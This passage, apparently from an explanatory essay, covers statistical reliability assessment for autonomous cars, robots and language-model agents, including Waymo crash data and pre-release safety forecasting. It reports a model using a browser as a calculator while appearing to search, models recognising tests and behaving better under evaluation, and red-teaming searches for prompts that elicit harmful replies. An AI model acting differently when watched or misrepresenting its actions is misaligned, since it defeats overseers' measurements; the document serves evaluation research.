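Paired tests are more useful for measuring averages. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a statistical technique called *control variates* to combine a few real tests with many simulated ones. They start with n paired tests, which give a real result F and a simulated result G for the same scenario. They then simulate k more scenarios of the same kind without real tests. The estimate of the real average is

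average F in the pairs − β × (average G in the pairs − average G in the extra simulations)

where β measures how strongly the real result changes with the simulated one.

Suppose a car passes other vehicles at an average distance of 10 metres in 100 real drives. The simulator gives 9 metres for the same drives and 8.5 metres for 900 others, so the 100 real drives were evidently a little easier than usual. If β is 0.9, the corrected estimate is 10 − 0.9 × (9 − 8.5) = 9.55 metres. The simulator is a metre too low on the 100 real drives, but this doesn't bias the result, because the formula uses only the difference between the two simulated averages.

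Luo and colleagues show that with the best choice of β,

variance = (1/n) × [1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)] × (variance of F)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. If ρ is zero, the simulations contribute nothing, and the best β is zero. If ρ is 1 and k is very large, the error nearly disappears.

A test of the method on a self-driving car at junctions used 138 paired drives and 781 extra simulations. The paired measurements of distance to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. The method moved the estimated average from 10.6 to 9.6 and reduced its variance by 83%. Real driving alone would have needed 807 drives to match that precision.

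The result was much worse for a four-legged robot. The team compared how accurately it followed speed commands in 200 real runs and in simulation. The correlation between real and simulated results was only 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by less than 1%. The team then trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the runs used for training could no longer count towards the estimate. The best version cut the variance by 6%, which is equivalent to about 13 extra real runs. Luo and colleagues report a gain equivalent to 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the training runs.

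*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) adds confidence intervals that hold for any number of tests. In one of its methods, testers calculate an interval for the average simulated result and another for the average difference between real and simulated results in paired tests, then combine the two. If a robot succeeds in 90% of simulations, give or take 1 point, and does 5 points worse in reality, give or take 4, the combined interval for its real success rate is 80% to 90%.

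These methods work poorly for very small failure probabilities. If the true probability is one in a million and a developer runs 1,000 pairs, every real result will almost certainly be a pass. The real results then don't vary, so the method has no correlation to use and estimates a failure probability of zero, with an apparent error of zero. Luo and colleagues say that their analysis covers averages and assumes that all tests come from the real distribution of scenarios, while developers often collect dangerous scenarios on purpose.

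A developer who wants to find failures can run the next real tests in scenarios with a high predicted risk. To predict that risk, Parashar and colleagues first train a model on the available real results. They then apply a similar correction separately to each neighbourhood of similar scenarios, using simulations of nearby scenarios to adjust the model's prediction. The real tests show engineers where simulated failures also occur in the real system. To estimate a failure probability from the results, engineers would need to know how likely the method was to select each test.

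### What deployed fleets add

A fleet in service encounters situations at their real frequencies and under real physics, including conditions that modellers forgot, at least where it operates. Waymo publishes the most detailed figures for driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash rates below are per million miles and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

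| Outcome | Waymo rate | Human benchmark | Crashes, actual and expected | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 and 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 and 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 and 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

The crash counts are derived from Waymo's published differences and percentages, and the intervals are calculated from those counts, treating the human rate as exact. In an earlier study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a published interval of 87% to 99%.

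The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Crash rates differ between parts of a city, so Waymo reweights the human rates by where its own cars drive, using the method described above. The reweighting can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the benchmark to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction already covers the underreporting that leads Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) to suggest that the cars are probably even safer than the figures show. That argument is stronger for the other two outcomes, which have no such correction.

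An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The count of 64 implies a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76% for the 68% reduction.

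Overall, IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's 82%. For all police-reportable crashes, IIHS's city results ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, so the size of the benefit there depends heavily on which crashes are included.

The choice of human drivers to compare against matters less. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for new models with modern driver assistance.

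All these results come from a limited operating domain. Waymo says its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, and the benchmark excludes freeways. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Applying the results to a snowy city would raise the omitted-condition problem again, because no ratio c relates a domain without snow to one with it. The results don't apply to other companies' cars either. IIHS points out that other operators do not publish their driverless mileage, so no one can calculate their crash rates.

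### Checking a simulated estimate against a fleet

Fleet data can expose an estimate that is badly wrong. Suppose a developer's simulations had predicted 0.001 serious-injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, the chance of three or more such crashes in 271.3 million miles would be about 1 in 370, so the fleet's record of three crashes would mean the prediction was almost certainly too low. A prediction of 0.01 would match the record well, but so would 0.003 or 0.03, because three crashes narrow the rate only to between about 0.002 and 0.03.

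Deaths are even rarer, and at the 2013 US average rate human drivers would have caused about three over the same distance. A fleet that drove this far without a death would still be just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated it would need to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the human average.

A match between the predicted and observed number of collisions can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a developer expects a close cut-in every 1,000 miles, and its simulations show a collision in one of every 10,000 cut-ins, so it predicts 27 such collisions in 271 million miles. If 27 occurred but cut-ins were only half as common as expected, each cut-in would be twice as likely to cause a collision as in the simulator. The fleet would have logged about 136,000 cut-ins, enough to measure their frequency very precisely, so the developer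 can check the predicted frequency separately from the collision rate.

Developers can also check a simulation by comparing the types of crash it predicts with the types that occur. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* looks at each type's share of all crashes, which falls if that type declines more than crashes overall. In Waymo's injury figures, collisions between vehicles at intersections make up 39% of the expected human crashes but 8% of Waymo's. The share of front-to-rear collisions rises from 17% to 48%, although their number falls by almost half. If a simulation predicted the right total but mostly intersection crashes, the developer would know that the simulation was wrong about how the car fails.

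The fleet's record also combines many versions of the software, while a simulated estimate normally covers only one. Before deploying each release, Waymo decides whether it is safe enough, and later uses the crash data to check the process behind those decisions. A good record is evidence that the process has worked so far, but a new release could contain a new fault.

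## Can the method be applied to language-model agents?

The method can apply to language-model services that answer separate requests from ordinary users. So far it applies only partly to *agents*, which are language models that carry out tasks by running programs, editing files or using websites.

A language model builds its reply piece by piece, choosing each piece at random according to probabilities it calculates. The same request can therefore get a good answer or a harmful one, so the failure probability is again the sum of p(x) × r(x) over all requests, where p(x) is how often request x arrives and r(x) is the probability that the reply to it is a failure.

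### What each part of the framework becomes

| Part | Aircraft or drone | Chat service | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Weather, other aircraft, sensor errors | The user's message and the conversation so far | The task, plus the state of files, tools and websites |
| Failure | Near mid-air collision | Seriously wrong advice, disclosure of private data | The same, plus any harmful action along the way |
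| Unit of exposure | Encounter, flight or hour | Reply or conversation | Whole task |
| Operating domain | Permitted weather and airspace | Permitted users, topics and languages | Permitted tools and actions, degree of human supervision |
| Judge of failure | A formula | People or another model | People or another model, using activity logs |

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure, when the tasks follow an operational profile. The researchers assume that every task starts in a fresh session, which makes the tasks independent. An agent that remembers earlier tasks breaks this assumption, and they say that assessing such an agent needs a fundamentally different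 model.

The unit of exposure matters as much for agents as it does for aircraft. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) suggests counting whole tasks and also judging the intermediate actions. An agent might delete the wrong file before giving a correct answer.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes something close to an operational design domain for agents. It describes a deployment in terms of the agent's autonomy, its operating context, the actions it may take and the safeguards that contain its errors. Any reliability claim comes with a list of changes that would invalidate it. The proposal has not yet been tested on real deployments.

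### Frequencies from a short usage log

In November 2026, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, extended this approach to several agents working together. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the demands into subdomains of similar difficulty and count how many logged demands fall into each. If m of M demands belong to a subdomain, its expected share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s).
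2. Test each agent in each subdomain and calculate a range for its failure probability, using many different priors.
3. Combine the agents' failure probabilities according to the logic of the workflow.
4. Weight the result for each subdomain by its share of demands.

The formula in step 1 is the *imprecise Dirichlet model*. It treats the prior belief of the assessor, who doesn't have to say which subdomains the demands belong to, as s imaginary demands. The lower limit comes from counting them all in other subdomains, and the upper limit comes from counting them all in this one.

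Suppose a log contains 40 routine requests and 10 complex ones, and s is 2. The share of complex requests is then between 10/52 and 12/52, or 0.19 to 0.23. A kind of request absent from the log would get a range of 0 to 0.04, so the assessor could not ignore it.

Three agents answer every request, and a program takes a majority vote. Each agent fails on 1% of routine requests. On complex requests, their failure probabilities are 2%, 10% and 30%. If Φ is the probability that at least two agents fail, and the voting program itself fails with probability v, then

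system failure probability = v + (1 − v) × Φ

For independent agents with failure probabilities a, b and c, Φ is ab + ac + bc − 2abc. This gives the following results:

| | Routine | Complex | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent alone | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Vote, if the voting program never fails | 0.0003 | 0.037 | 0.007 to 0.009 |
| Vote, if the voting program fails 1% of the time | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.017 to 0.019 |

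Voting helps if the voting program is perfect, but a 1% chance of that program failing makes the team worse than its best member. Adding agents can't reduce the team's failure probability below v, the probability that the voting program fails.

The ranges in the last column reflect only the choice of prior, so they are too narrow to serve as confidence intervals. Another 50 requests could easily include a different number of complex ones. With 10 complex requests out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is roughly 0.11 to 0.33, which would widen the last range to about 0.014 to 0.022.

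The agents may also fail together, for example because they share a prompt or learned from the same data. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore let the assessor attribute a fraction of the best agent's failures to a cause that makes all three agents fail. If that fraction is 1, the team cannot be more reliable than its best agent.

### The chemical-hazard case study

Tunctürk and colleagues tried the method on a workflow that reads web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and extracts a substance's official hazard statements. Three models each processed nine substances ten times. The table shows the results, with failure probabilities weighted on the assumption that 80% of demands concern substances with two or more hazard statements.

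| | Failed runs | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.0005 to 0.036 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 0.082 to 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 0.339 to 0.377 |
| Vote, calculated from the three agents | – | 0.036 to 0.062 |
| Vote, estimated from its actual results | 1 of 90 | 0.012 to 0.050 |

Voting protected against the weakest model but was not clearly better than the best one. The calculation assumes that the voting program fails on 0.1% of demands. If it failed on 5%, voting would lose most of its advantage over Gemini.

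The calculation left out the cause of the single failed vote. A server error removed one model's answer, so the vote could succeed only if the other two agreed, but one of them omitted a statement.

Ten runs on the same substance are not ten independent demands. When the team counted substances instead of runs, the range for GPT-5-mini became 0.004 to 0.335 and the calculated range for the vote became 0.048 to 0.407. These ranges overlap too much for the data to distinguish GPT-5-mini from the vote. The team didn't use the imprecise Dirichlet model, because they chose the 80% figure instead of estimating it from a log. A log would have been hard to use anyway, because assigning a new substance to a subdomain requires already knowing its hazard statements.

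### Why one published failure rate is not enough

Zhao argues that reliability belongs to a model together with a particular group of users. One reason is that users differ in their mix of tasks. In the evaluation by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's tasks resemble the first test and 10% the second, the failure rate is about 13%. With those proportions reversed, it is about 41%. Assuming an equal mix gives 27%, which is too high for the first user and too low for the second.

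Users also phrase the same task differently. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, altered the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. An operational profile for a language model therefore has to cover how often users request each task and how often they phrase it in each way. Users can even disagree about what counts as a failure. One customer may be satisfied when a chatbot passes a billing dispute to a human, while another may have wanted an immediate answer.

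Zhao proposes replacing a single score with a claim about a named group, a defined failure and one version of the service. In an invented example, a company will accept a support chatbot only if the company is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in a serious failure. Tests give an estimated failure rate of 1.8%, but the upper confidence limit is 2.9%, so the company can't accept the chatbot yet.

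This increases the amount of testing needed. Testing the 2.5% limit takes 119 independent conversations if there are no failures, and separate claims for 20 user groups would take 2,380. Statistical models can reduce this number by sharing evidence between groups, but each group's result then depends partly on the others. In the chemical study, none of the three models tested failed on substances with a single hazard statement, yet the upper limits on their failure rates for those substances ranged from 0.08 to 0.14 because of their failures on other substances.

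A developer can publish a failure rate for each type of task, as with each type of weather for the drone, and users can weight those rates by how often they give the agent each type. This works only if each user's wording resembles the wording in the tests.

### Searching for likely prompts

For language models, the counterpart of most-likely failure analysis is a search for ordinary prompts that lead to harmful replies. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) adapted adaptive stress testing for this purpose in *ASTPrompter*. They trained a program to write text that led a model to produce unsafe content, and rewarded it when the text was also probable. They measured likelihood by the probability that the tested model would write the text itself, which may differ greatly from how often people type it.

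Likelihood also favours short prompts, because every extra word lowers it. Hardy and colleagues divide the log-probability by the length of the text. This removes the bias, but the resulting score no longer ranks failures by how often they occur.

Ranking groups of failures avoids the problem. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of innocent questions that often lead a model to break its developer's rules of conduct. One program proposes categories, another writes realistic questions in each, and a third scores the replies. Both search methods in the paper found categories that led to worse behavior than those found by random sampling with the same number of questions. In one example, questions in Chinese asking for a list of future technological developments were much more likely to produce claims that AI would rule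 humanity.

A category's score is an average over its questions, so it doesn't account for how common the category is. Suppose one category makes up a millionth of all questions and fails half the time, while another makes up a thousandth and fails 1% of the time. The second causes 20 times as many failures but gets a much lower score. Developers with usage records could multiply each category's score by its frequency to decide which to fix first.

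### Estimating rare failures before release

Early work on rare outputs used simple settings. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) found that importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from a model's internal activity, and that both were better than ordinary sampling.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates r(x) for full replies. It first shows why one reply per request is not enough. When asked once, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. Over 10,000 replies per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, and Qwen to 64%.

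To avoid so much sampling, they draw replies from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then weight each failure as in ordinary importance sampling. With 500 replies, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so most outside assessors can't use it. Ordinary rewordings of a request also changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude, so a low r(x) for one wording is weak evidence that it is low for others.

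In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a large one. They estimate r(x) for each prompt and look at how the highest values grow with the number of prompts. In their model, −ln r falls by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an r of at least 10^-4, and one in 1,000 has an r of at least 10^-3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. Shrinking it by a quarter again gives a forecast of 10^-2.25, or about 0.006, for one prompt in 10,000, and the next step gives about 0.02 for one in 100,000. When the team used 900 prompts to forecast the highest r among 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that the later prompts come from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

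OpenAI uses real conversations as its model of the operating domain. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations, replace the last reply with one generated by an unreleased model, and count the failures. This resembles log replay for cars, and it provides p(x) without anyone having to specify it. The team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and compared the forecasts with the rates after release.

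OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The team predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, but later found it doing so in 35.2.

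The method was most useful when behaviour changed. Of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate for eight than assuming that the previous model's rate would continue. Across all 20 kinds, it was not reliably better than that assumption. OpenAI says it can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

### Uncertain judges and changing use

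A formula can detect a near mid-air collision, but a person or another model has to judge whether advice is seriously wrong. Suppose a service fails once in 10,000 replies, and the person or model grading it detects every failure but also flags one good reply in 1,000. The grader will flag about 11 replies in 10,000, and ten of them will be false alarms.

Experts can recheck the flagged replies with fairly little effort. Finding failures that the grader missed is harder, because they are among the many replies that passed. Zhao recommends having experts audit a sample of both flagged and passed replies, estimating the grader's error rates from it, and including the uncertainty in those rates in the final interval. Using several graders does not replace this audit, since they may share a bias. The OpenAI team showed that it could predict its graders' verdicts, but not that the verdicts were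 correct, because it used the same graders before and after release.

The way people use a chatbot can also change within weeks. But for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that changes in users' conversations mattered less than differences between the test software and the real service. If the test software had matched the service perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suggest using the most recent conversations. That may not be enough when a new model can do things the old one couldn't, because people will bring it tasks that no earlier conversation contains.

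### Models that recognise a test

The earlier formula s = f(x) assumes that a system responds to an input in the same way in a test and in operation. A language model may behave better in a test if it can tell that it is being tested, and its measured failure probability would then be too low.

Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. This is good evidence that the replays look realistic, although it doesn't directly show that a model behaves the same way in replayed and real conversations.

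Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and websites, and letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The team instead had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code and past tool responses, a judging model mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the rate was 11.6%. The judge was GPT-5.4, an older model than the GPT-5.5 agent under test, so the agent might notice flaws that the judge missed.

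### Attackers

Attackers look for a model's weaknesses and share what they find, whereas weather doesn't change in response to a drone's weaknesses. Suppose ordinary users encounter a certain failure once in a million conversations, one conversation in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and attackers cause the failure 20% of the time. The overall failure probability is then about three in a million. If news of a successful attack spreads and attackers start one conversation in 1,000, the probability rises to about 200 in a million, even though the model and its ordinary users haven't changed.

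An assessor could estimate the current share of attacks from a log, but that share depends partly on how well the attacks work. Jones and colleagues can forecast the results of a fixed method of generating attacks, but acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. Zhao proposes limiting the reliability claim to a stated population of users and making a separate security argument based on adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning. The worst case matters more than the average for an attack that needs to succeed only once, such as obtaining instructions for a weapon.

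Probability estimates can still help to defend a model. Wu and Hilton point out that developers could train a model to reduce the estimated probability of a harmful output, instead of correcting only the harmful outputs testers have already found. This would give the model a signal to learn from even when every sampled reply was harmless. They say stronger worst-case guarantees will require better ways to estimate low probabilities.
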